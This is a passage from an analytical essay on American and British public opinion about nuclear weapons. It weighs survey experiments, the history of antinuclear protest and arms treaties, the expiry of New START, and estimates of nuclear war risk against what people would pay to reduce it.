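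Support for cuts fell when Russia would not have to match them. Only 33 per cent chose a plan to scrap the land-based missiles and go down to 1,150 deployed warheads while Russia kept 1,550. Another 28 per cent would scrap the missiles but put more warheads on submarines and bombers to make up the difference, and 32 per cent would replace the old missiles with new ones. About 60 per cent therefore wanted to stay level with Russia, even after reading that 1,150 warheads would be plenty to deter anyone. Many people seem to want lower numbers only if the other side accepts them too, which helps to explain the polls of 2026.

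People were less consistent about a proposal to put low-yield warheads, which are less powerful than ordinary strategic ones, on submarine missiles. Its supporters argued that the United States needs to be able to answer a low-yield Russian strike with one of its own. Sixty-five per cent backed the proposal. But when the researchers asked the same people immediately afterwards about the principle behind it, only 43 per cent agreed that the country must be able to retaliate in kind, while 49 per cent said the ability to launch a major strike was enough. Some respondents therefore supported the weapon without accepting the main reason for it. As in the question about China, a specific example of a rival's actions seems to have increased support for new weapons.

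Kull and colleagues briefed everyone, so their study can't show how much the briefing changed people's minds. A rough comparison is the January 2026 poll, in which 87 per cent of voters wanted to accept Russia's offer to keep to the limits for another year. In 2019, 82 per cent of the briefed voters supported a five-year extension. The questions and circumstances differed, but the small gap suggests that support for limits doesn't depend on ignorance of the arguments against them, since the briefed voters had spent half an hour with those arguments.

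### What The Day After could show

The broadcast of *The Day After* in November 1983 reminded more people of nuclear war than any researcher could have. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) describe a household survey they began two weeks before the broadcast and repeated afterwards. They wanted to know how much people thought about nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. These are roughly the questions that matter to the second and third readings of the public's quiet.

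A before-and-after survey of a real broadcast captures what people do in their own homes, which a laboratory study doesn't. But people chose whether to watch, so viewers may already have differed from everyone else. Publicity about the film also reached people who missed it, so comparing viewers with non-viewers could understate the effect of the whole event, even if it correctly measured the effect of the broadcast itself. The extra thinking about nuclear war that Fiske described lasted only weeks.

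Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared three weeks before the film. A box beside it invited frightened readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the magazine promised to deliver the letters. Powell sees a "striking dissonance" between the size of the catastrophe and that of the remedy, which may have reminded readers how little control they had.

### A minute of nuclear winter

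Forty years later, a University of Cambridge study, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023), tested the effect of information about nuclear winter in a randomised experiment. It surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online panel. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics explaining how soot could block the sun and how many people might starve. The other half saw none of this material. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and rated several possible responses.

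The table gives the percentage who supported a nuclear strike on Russia. The rows for other respondents come from subtracting the party supporters from the totals.

| Group | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 21.1 | 17.5 | −3.6 |
| Democrats | 24.6 | 15.8 | −8.8 |
| Other Americans | 17.2 | 19.6 | +2.4 |
| All Britons | 20.9 | 18.0 | −2.9 |
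| Conservatives | 33.3 | 22.3 | −11.0 |
| Other Britons | 18.7 | 17.2 | −1.5 |

Ingram emphasises that support fell by a third among voters for the parties then in government, the Democrats and the Conservatives. That is correct as a proportion, but in the full samples support fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points. In the United States the fall came entirely from Democrats. Among other Americans, support was slightly higher for those who had seen the graphics, though that difference is small enough to be chance. It isn't obvious why information about soot should lower support only among voters for the president's party, and striking results in subgroups often disappear when somebody repeats the study.

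Ingram also describes the results as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. In a simple test on the numbers of supporters, they are not significant at that level for either country alone, but they are when the two countries are combined. The graphics probably had some effect, though probably a small one.

One reason may be that support for a nuclear strike was already low. About 79 per cent of the Americans who saw no graphics declined to support one, and most people in both countries preferred other responses, such as sanctions. Someone who already opposes nuclear retaliation has little room to change their answer after learning that it might cause a famine.

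The experiment gave people new facts as well as a reminder. Only 7.5 per cent of Americans and 3.2 per cent of Britons said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent media or culture. A person who had knowingly accepted the risk of nuclear war could reasonably reconsider on learning that the war might starve billions of people in countries that took no part in it. The small fall in support could therefore have happened whether people had accepted the risk or had not been thinking about it. Ingram did not ask the participants again later, so nobody knows whether the fall lasted.

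### Support for using the weapons

Most experiments in this field test whether people would use nuclear weapons, which is a separate question from how many their country should own. Someone who believes in deterrence may want a large arsenal but hope it is never used. Another person might approve of a nuclear strike in a desperate war and still think a few hundred warheads are enough.

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the best-known experiment, published in 2017. They asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers unless the United States ended it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. According to Scientific American, about 56 per cent approved of the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranians, and approval fell to about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. In both cases, around 59 per cent would support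 a president who had ordered it.

People answer very differently when asked about a general rule. In a YouGov survey of 1,500 Americans for UMass Amherst, 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. If the two surveys describe the same public, about three in ten Americans would forbid such strikes in general but approve of one that killed two million people. The scenario gives them a reason to break the rule, which is saving the lives of 20,000 soldiers. It also leaves out much that would matter in a real war, such as what other countries would do next.

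People's answers also depend on the options they are given. The experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* used the same Iranian scenario but varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war went on, from 100 to 40,000. Support for the bomb rose with that number, but it was substantial even at 100 deaths. Respondents first compared the ground war with a single bomb, which would kill either 100,000 or two million people. Later they compared the ground war with both bombs. Some people who had rejected the smaller bomb came to support it once the larger one made it seem less bad by comparison.

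Respondents' attitudes to punishment were also a good predictor of their choice. Those who supported the death penalty or believed that some people deserve to suffer were more likely to choose the bomb. They may have wanted to punish Iran for starting the war, which has little to do with how they judge the yearly risk of living with nuclear weapons.

*Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an experiment in which some people read about what nuclear and conventional strikes do to buildings and the surrounding environment, and others read about what they do to people, including burns and lasting radiation injuries. Americans who received such descriptions were significantly less likely to support using nuclear weapons. This fits the idea of psychic numbing, but it's also possible that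 respondents hadn't known about the injuries.

### Arguments that meet a reply

Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, gave Americans messages against using nuclear weapons in a conflict and then showed them arguments on the other side. They did this because people in an ordinary information experiment answer right after hearing one side, whereas in a real crisis politicians and commentators would argue the opposite case within hours.

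Most of the messages had modest effects, and the counter-arguments largely undid them. Appeals to law and morality did little. But one message still worked after people had heard the counter-argument. It was a warning that if the United States used nuclear weapons, other countries would be more likely to use them later, perhaps against America or its allies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from the two researchers' own circle at Stanford, gives three conditions for a lasting effect. The message has to raise something people had not already considered, seem relevant to them in the decision they face, and remain persuasive after they have heard the other side.

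This result is awkward for campaigners who hope to change opinion by conveying the scale of the suffering, because the argument with a lasting effect was about the future safety of Americans. Respondents had apparently not considered this one practical consequence until they were given a short message about it. That gives some support to the inattention view, but in a narrower form than Anders or Lifton had in mind.

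The study also suggests that one-sided tests overstate what a campaign could achieve. Participants in Ingram's experiment learned that the scale of nuclear winter is in dispute, but they didn't hear from the scientists who doubt that much soot would reach the stratosphere. A public campaign about nuclear winter would face those scientists on television. However, "lasted" here means that the effect survived a counter-argument, which doesn't show that it would survive six months.

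### Officers, strategists and attentive citizens

If the effects of information in experiments are too brief to change much, researchers can instead study people who already have it. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on support for nuclear use with three groups: members of the American public before the war in Ukraine, members of the public after it began, and American military officers and strategists. The officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, were also less willing to use them.

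Logan argues that most people think little about nuclear weapons and know little about them, so support for nuclear use in surveys is high partly because respondents are making up an opinion on the spot. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also found signs of limited knowledge. Only 43 per cent of Americans told it that they were at least somewhat familiar with the effects of nuclear weapons, and people tend to overrate their own knowledge.

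But Logan did not assign knowledge or concern at random. People may read more about nuclear weapons because they already dislike them. Officers differ from the public in training and career, and they have to think about what happens after the first strike. So the study shows that informed people are more reluctant, but not that information made them reluctant. The effects in the experiments were short-lived, which is a reason to doubt that a leaflet would make an average citizen think like an officer, though years of study might.

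Reluctance to use nuclear weapons also doesn't make the officers opponents of present policy. The acceptance view implies that the people who know most about nuclear weapons will be comfortable with how their country handles them, and an officer who would hate to use the weapons may still be comfortable with having 3,700 of them. One would hope that anyone who believes the weapons' purpose is to deter would be reluctant to use them.

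The war in Ukraine was a chance to see whether a real crisis changes attitudes more than an experiment does. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians after the full-scale invasion. By then, Russians had lived through months of war and heard their officials and television hosts make nuclear threats, a stronger reminder of the danger than any graphic. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO had stayed much the same. Some Russians may have been afraid to answer frankly, but this would hide a change only if that fear grew after the invasion.

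### Which predictions held

If the acceptance view is right, reminders should hardly change what people want. This was roughly true for the use of nuclear weapons, where the effects were mostly small or short-lived. But people who already oppose nuclear strikes, as most of Ingram's respondents did, would also give the same answer after a reminder. The large effects of wording fit poorly with the idea that the public has reached a settled judgement, since someone who has weighed the matter carefully should not find a bomb more acceptable because it appears beside a bigger one.

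The Maryland study is better evidence of acceptance, because 85 per cent of its voters wanted a retaliatory force after reading a case against having one. They had considered the danger, if only for half an hour, and most judged that the country needs nuclear weapons as long as others have them. But voters did not accept an arsenal without limits. In January 2026, 72 per cent thought that removing all limits would make the United States less secure, and 57 per cent wanted deeper cuts. The government let the limits lapse the following month and has not negotiated a replacement.

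The inattention view is right that the public pays little attention. Few people knew that New START was about to expire, and nearly half were surprised by the size of their own country's arsenal. Its prediction that information would change what people want was less accurate, partly because most people already say they want what arms controllers want. More attention might instead affect how much the issue matters when they vote. In the January poll, 54 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured a deal with Russia and 41 per cent said it would make no difference, but this is easy to say in a poll and elections depend on many other things. Attention could also increase support for nuclear weapons. CSIS cites research in which people who saw a greater risk became more supportive of the weapons, and in the question about China, 40 per cent favoured expansion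 after a single sentence about a threat.

For arms limits, the pattern is closest to the third view, because a large majority wants something its government is not doing and few people press for it. This inference is indirect. Of these researchers, only Schofield and Pavelchak set out to measure whether people thought they could influence the outcome. In the other studies, a respondent who wanted a treaty but felt helpless looks the same as one who wanted a treaty but didn't much care.

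To test the inattention view more fairly, researchers would need to give the Maryland briefing to a random half of the sample, ask everyone how large the arsenal should be and how much their answer would affect their vote, and ask again six months later. None of the experiments described here did this. Ingram, Logan, and Sagan and Valentino all asked about using the weapons, Kull and colleagues had no unbriefed group, and the researchers who studied *The Day After* could not choose who watched it.

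## Whether public pressure has reduced arsenals

Some people may stay quiet about nuclear weapons because they think protest is useless, a belief that the history of the Cold War can help to check. Lawrence Wittner, a historian at the State University of New York at Albany, thinks it is wrong. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, a summary of a talk on his book, Wittner sees three waves of antinuclear protest since 1945 and considers public opinion the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit their weapons. The first wave, in the late 1940s, faded as the Cold War intensified. The other two are better test cases because they preceded the test ban treaty of 1963 and the INF Treaty of 1987.

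### Fallout and the test ban

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away and contributed to the death of one crew member. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90, a carcinogen produced by nuclear explosions, was appearing in American wheat and milk.

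The magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. It campaigned against nuclear testing through newspaper advertisements signed by famous people, and thousands of people came to its 1960 rally in New York. Boyer reports that by late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in effect.

President Eisenhower's remarks to colleagues are good evidence that public opinion mattered, because he did not share the campaigners' view of nuclear tests. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1958 he said that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is", according to Wittner's *The Anniversary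 the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* (History News Network). That August he announced that the United States would stop testing if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. The Soviet Union had already announced its own halt, which added to the pressure, and Eisenhower's scientific advisers had told him that a ban would leave the United States ahead.

The testing halt collapsed in 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in the next two years. Cousins then became an unofficial messenger between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* describes how Cousins spent six hours with an angry Khrushchev in April 1963, and then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Russians an end to the Cold War. Kennedy gave one in June, based partly on Cousins's draft. In August, the United States, the Soviet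 Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 after a public campaign that Cousins directed.

Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he hoped a ban would isolate China, which was about to test its first bomb. In The New York Review of Books in 1970, the journalist I. F. Stone doubted that public opinion alone would have been enough. He gave more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's need to spend less on arms.

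Public opinion also can't explain the exemption for underground tests, which was made because negotiators could not agree on how many times a year inspectors might visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered two or three visits, and Kennedy would consider five or six. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, finds the same pattern in several Cold War cases. Protest could put arms control on the agenda, and supporters could later help a treaty through the Senate, but neither had much influence on the details once serious negotiations began.

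The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, recommended the treaty to senators partly because it would prolong America's technological lead. The public campaign against testing had largely ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, which benefited public health, but it had not removed any warheads.

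### The quiet after 1963

Public attention fell sharply within two years. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964.

Stone thought the campaign against testing had succeeded because it frightened people about their children's milk, and that the more familiar danger of nuclear war could not keep them involved once the milk was safe. If so, many opponents of testing had never objected strongly to the weapons themselves.

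Boyer attributes the quiet partly to a belief that the danger had shrunk. He thinks the treaties of the period gave an impression of progress but did little to slow the arms race, although he thinks relations between the superpowers did improve. The weapons were also harder to notice once testing moved underground and the government stopped urging people to build shelters. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, which gave the atom a better image.

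Nuclear strategy had also become so specialised that outsiders could barely follow it, though its main conclusion was reassuring. McNamara explained publicly that the weapons were meant to make an attack suicidal, which suggested that the arms race might end in a stable draw. People who found this convincing may have accepted the risk, at least in part. Others, including some radicals, had left the matter to experts. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left, distrusted the government on almost everything but assumed that its managers were rational enough to avoid nuclear war.

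The Vietnam War drew away most of the attention that nuclear weapons still received. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. SANE's board put disarmament ninth on the agenda of a 1966 meeting devoted mostly to Vietnam, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

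Boyer considers Lifton's idea of psychic numbing suggestive but incomplete, because it can't explain why people were alarmed in 1959 and calm in 1965. The same objection applies to the idea that the public made up its mind about the bomb soon after Hiroshima and has accepted the risk ever since. Vietnam did not make nuclear war any less likely, so it is hard to argue that people reconsidered because the chance of war had changed.

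### The freeze and the European missiles

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that American peace groups unite behind the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many groups had been asking only the United States to stop, and Forsberg expected a mutual freeze to be far more popular.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly support for a nuclear freeze spread. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied for one in New York, the largest political demonstration in the United States up to then. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, where about a third of the American electorate could vote on it, and it won in nine. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by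 278 votes to 149, but the Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected one in October by 58 to 40.

Western Europeans protested against NATO's plan to station American missiles in their region. About 550,000 people marched in The Hague in October 1983, nearly 4 per cent of the Dutch population. The first missiles still arrived in Europe the following month.

By the end of 1984 the campaigners for a nuclear freeze seemed to have lost. Reagan had easily won re-election, and no freeze was under negotiation. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by NuclearBan.US, a group that campaigns for the ban treaty, argues that four years of protest had not changed American nuclear policy at all and that the movement then nearly died out. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, thinks Reagan had undercut the movement in 1983 by proposing a missile defence, which offered frightened people a different solution.

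Antinuclear protests in Europe changed what the American government offered the Soviet Union. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* quotes several officials who said they expected Moscow to refuse. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said that some of the plan's designers wanted a proposal "which would not get a yes", so that the missiles could go ahead. They also needed to respond to the protests. Reagan recalled that "thousands of Europeans were taking to the streets", and said this was why he decided to propose the plan. One official, Richard Burt, told a British activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners.

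Gorbachev later accepted it. By then the American government could hardly reject its own proposal, and the result was the INF Treaty.

### Who deserves the credit

Wittner gives most of the credit to the protesters. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence that Trump, Putin and Xi repeated in Shenzhen. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and to Reagan's re-election.

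James Goodby, a former American ambassador, thinks this underrates Reagan. In the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition*, he calls Reagan the most antinuclear president since the bomb appeared and says he disliked the earlier agreements because they did not go far enough. Stan Riveles, a former arms negotiator, agrees that officials responded to the movement every day, but says they were also shaping public opinion, for example with the zero option.

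Events before Gorbachev took power in March 1985 suggest that neither leaders' convictions nor public protest alone explains the reductions. Knopf finds that Reagan's government had meant to postpone talks until it had modernised its weapons, and that the freeze campaign in the early 1980s made it start earlier. But the talks produced no treaty while the protests were at their largest, and Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983.

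Soviet economic trouble doesn't explain the timing well either. The economy was already weak under Yuri Andropov, who let the talks collapse, and the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles that Gorbachev agreed to destroy. This suggests that Gorbachev made a large difference. But the protests had some influence on his convictions. He met Western campaigners often and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He was speaking to an American newspaper and may have been flattering its readers, but he had also halted Soviet nuclear tests for a time, as campaigners had urged.

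Most plausibly, protest led to the offer and Gorbachev accepted it. Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons may explain why he stood by the offer even though some of his advisers had hoped the Soviet Union would reject it.

A single episode can't show how often protest has such effects, so Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, statistically analysed American decisions across the Cold War. He found that protest was a significant source of the government's willingness to seek talks on strategic weapons. But there were only a few such decisions, and an international crisis could have prompted both the protests and the talks.

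### Growth amid protest and cuts amid quiet

The size of the American stockpile is hard to reconcile with the idea that public concern reduces arsenals. The figures below are from the Department of Energy.

| Period | Public attention | American stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1963 | High | 12,298 to 28,133 |
| 1967–1980 | Low | 31,255 to 24,104 |
| 1980–1986 | High, then falling | 24,104 to 23,317 |
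| 1991–1994 | Low | 19,008 to 10,979 |
| 2002–2010 | Very low | 10,457 to 5,066 |

The stockpile more than doubled during the campaign against testing and shrank most when hardly anyone was campaigning. This is partly because people become frightened when the superpowers are hostile and building weapons, so fear and growth tend to coincide even if fear doesn't cause growth. Delays also help explain the pattern, since a government may order warheads years before they enter the stockpile, and the INF Treaty came four years after the largest marches. Wittner argues that demonstrators were still pushing George H. W. Bush towards disarmament in 1989.

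A delayed response to earlier public pressure can't plausibly account for the cuts of 2002 to 2010. Wittner himself says that public concern was at an all-time low by then, and he blames the lack of pressure for the Senate's rejection of a complete test ban in 1999 and for George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Yet Bush halved the stockpile, so governments evidently can discard weapons they no longer want without pressure from protesters.

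Protest may do more to stop governments from acquiring new weapons they want than to reduce existing arsenals. Jimmy Carter's government planned about 200 MX missiles, each able to carry ten warheads. Reagan cut the plan to 100 in 1981, and the United States eventually deployed 50. Wittner attributes the reduction to grassroots opposition, though Congress also doubted that the missiles could survive a Soviet attack in their silos. If he is even partly right, the campaigns kept hundreds of warheads from being deployed, an effect that doesn't appear in stockpile figures.

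The Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank that supports nuclear deterrence, objects that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. Russians could not hold a referendum on a freeze, and the Chinese cannot now. This objection is serious against demands that one side disarm alone, but weaker against the freeze, which would have applied to both sides, or the zero option, which required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States did.

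### Why New START ended quietly

No crowds like those of 1982 gathered when New START expired in February 2026. Yet 91 per cent of voters wanted to keep or lower the treaty's limits, compared with an average of 72 per cent who supported the nuclear freeze in 1983 polls.

In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 opinion surveys with American decisions in four arms control cases between 1945 and 1980. Graham found that support below 50 per cent rarely influenced policy, that support of 60 to 69 per cent usually did, even against powerful officials, and that support of 80 per cent or more overcame all opposition. Given the size of the majorities in favour, these findings imply that the freeze should have become policy in 1983 and that New START should have had a successor.

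But Graham did not think numbers alone were enough. Opinion also had to reach decision-makers, and that depended on activists who understood it and knew how to use it. He found that people were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of arms control negotiations. A treaty's expiry is especially obscure. When the treaty expired, there was no fallout, no missiles arrived in anyone's village, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

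Campaigners also had no obvious opponent. Reagan's officials had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, while Trump said that he wanted a better treaty and that nuclear weapons were too powerful. Voters who believed him had little reason to protest. Wars in Ukraine and Iran also drew attention away from the issue, as Vietnam had in the 1960s. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these factors mattered.

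In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative ran a campaign in Washington called "Keep a Cap on Nukes", with posters that quoted Trump's own remarks in favour of limits, a 30-second television advertisement and paid work with social media influencers. The group reports millions of views and conversations in front of the posters. But the campaign was aimed mainly at Trump, who let the treaty lapse. SANE also began with advertisements but then organised local groups and rallies, and by mid-1982 the freeze campaign had supporters in three-quarters of congressional districts.

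Other campaigners have focused on the ban treaty. Its supporters first organised meetings to tell diplomats what a nuclear war would do. Knopf speculates that these meetings may have reduced the danger more than the treaty itself, by making officials think about the consequences. The Arms Control Association has revived an idea similar to Forsberg's, a freeze on the forces of the five recognised nuclear powers, but the proposal has no mass movement behind it so far.

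### If action seems useless

Fiske thought nobody really knew whether people who felt helpless about nuclear war were right. The record since 1954 suggests that they are wrong if they mean that governments ignore the public. Eisenhower stopped nuclear tests he considered harmless, and Reagan made an offer his own advisers hoped would fail, both at least partly in response to people with no official power.

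Campaigners against nuclear weapons tend not to get what they ask for. SANE wanted an end to all testing, and the freeze campaign wanted an immediate halt to the arms race, but neither got it while its movement was strong. Such a campaign is likely to achieve only a partial result, perhaps years later, and that result depends on a leader in another country.

Even people who helped bring about such results can easily miss them. Cortright, a veteran of the American peace movement, recalls that few activists recognised their part in ending the occupation of Iraq, and compares this with a 1987 meeting of German Greens to evaluate the INF Treaty. If activists overlook their own influence, people who have never campaigned are even less likely to notice it, and may feel more helpless than the history warrants.

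The history also suggests that a small effort might achieve the most by focusing on congressional funding. Treaties need a willing partner abroad, but Congress can refuse on its own to fund new weapons, as it did when it limited the MX to 50 missiles. The closest equivalent in 2026 is its funding to reopen missile tubes on submarines, which few voters have heard of.

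## How large the risk is, and what people would pay to lower it

People who have accepted a risk think that lowering it further is not worth the cost. If Americans have accepted the risk of nuclear war, their government should be spending about as much to reduce it as they would be willing to pay. Checking this requires an estimate of the risk and a price for reducing it, and experts disagree about both.

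### Near misses and models

One way to estimate the risk is to count the times a nuclear war might have started. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, listed 60 such incidents since 1945, a little under one a year. To turn that count into a probability, one must also know how likely each incident was to end in war. If the typical chance was 1 per cent, the risk was about 0.8 per cent a year, and if it was 0.1 per cent, about 0.08 per cent a year.

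Historians disagree about how close even famous incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch, while in others the submarine never came close to firing. Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than one in 100, according to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*.

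Another method breaks the path to war into steps. In a fault tree, which engineers use to study accidents, an analyst starts with the disaster, works backwards through the failures that could cause it and estimates the chance of each. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis like the Cuban one occurs once in 50 years. Suppose also that the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in it is between 10 and 50 per cent, and that the chance of this growing into a full-scale war is also between 10 and 50 per cent. The lowest and highest yearly risks are then

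0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 per cent

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* quotes the same range from a 2008 paper by the engineer Martin Hellman on crises of this kind between the United States and Russia. (*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* gives Hellman's range as 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.) In the example, if two steps are each uncertain by a factor of five, the answer is uncertain by a factor of 25.

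The example also leaves out wars that start in other ways, such as a false alarm in a quiet year. Baum and colleagues describe 14 routes to nuclear war but declined to estimate the probability of any of them because that would have taken "considerable guesswork".

### Asking forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of specialists, published as *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The typical participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys.

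A sample of the American public gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, twice the experts' figure, so underestimating the chance of war does not seem to be why the public is quiet. The estimate is still much lower than one would expect from YouGov's 2025 survey, in which 46 per cent thought a nuclear war likely within ten years, though YouGov did not specify a number of deaths.

Experts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but considered it much less likely. The median participant thought summits between hostile countries would not change the risk, which suggests that the Shenzhen meeting would not have changed many forecasts.

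The survey took place before New START expired. A later article based on it, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same two medians. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 27 people put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia by 2035 at 3 per cent if the treaty lapsed without a replacement, as it since has (*Conditional on New START not being renewed*, 2021).

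The table adds earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The last column spreads each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

| Event | Who estimated it | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear attack anywhere within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.1% |
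| The same | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| The same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| The same | American public, 2024 | 10% | 0.5% |
| US–Russian exchange by 2035 without New START | 27 forecasters on Metaculus | 3% | 0.3% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates answer different questions. A single nuclear explosion somewhere, perhaps set off by terrorists, is much more likely than a war that kills 800 million people. But the experts and superforecasters in 2024 answered the same question, and their medians differed by a factor of five. Participants who were more worried tended to mention current wars, new weapons and the decline of arms control, while the less worried stressed how long deterrence had worked. People who fear nuclear war may also be more likely to become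 nuclear experts.

There is little evidence to settle how large the risk is. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that past cases are too rare to support an empirical estimate, so analysts often have only expert judgement to go on. Experts in the 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. No attack happened in that time, but this hardly counts against the median answer of 20 per cent, since an event with that probability fails to happen four times out of five.

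The disagreement affects whether deterrence seems worth its risk. In the earlier example from Kydd's comparison, nuclear weapons broke even at a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, which lies between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median.

### The price of a small reduction in risk

The value of a statistical life is based on the money people trade for small changes in their own risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death, so that is the value of a statistical life in this group. This doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for $13 million.

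Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to lower a risk, or by observing what they pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages, and so on revealed preference, as Starr did. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly, gives $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

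Now suppose that a nuclear war would kill 110 million Americans, a third of the population, and that some policy lowers the chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves 110,000 American lives, which are worth

0.001 × 110,000,000 × $13,000,000 = $1.43 trillion

At $14.2 million a life, the total is $1.56 trillion. This implies that each American would pay about $4,300 once to lower their own chance of dying in a nuclear war by one in 3,000.

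Whether a policy could achieve such a reduction depends on how large the risk is now. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is about 2.5 per cent in a decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove a twenty-fifth of the risk. On the superforecasters' median, the same cut would remove a fifth. The policy would have to remove an even larger share, because both medians include wars that might not kill any Americans, such as one between India and Pakistan.

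### What governments spend

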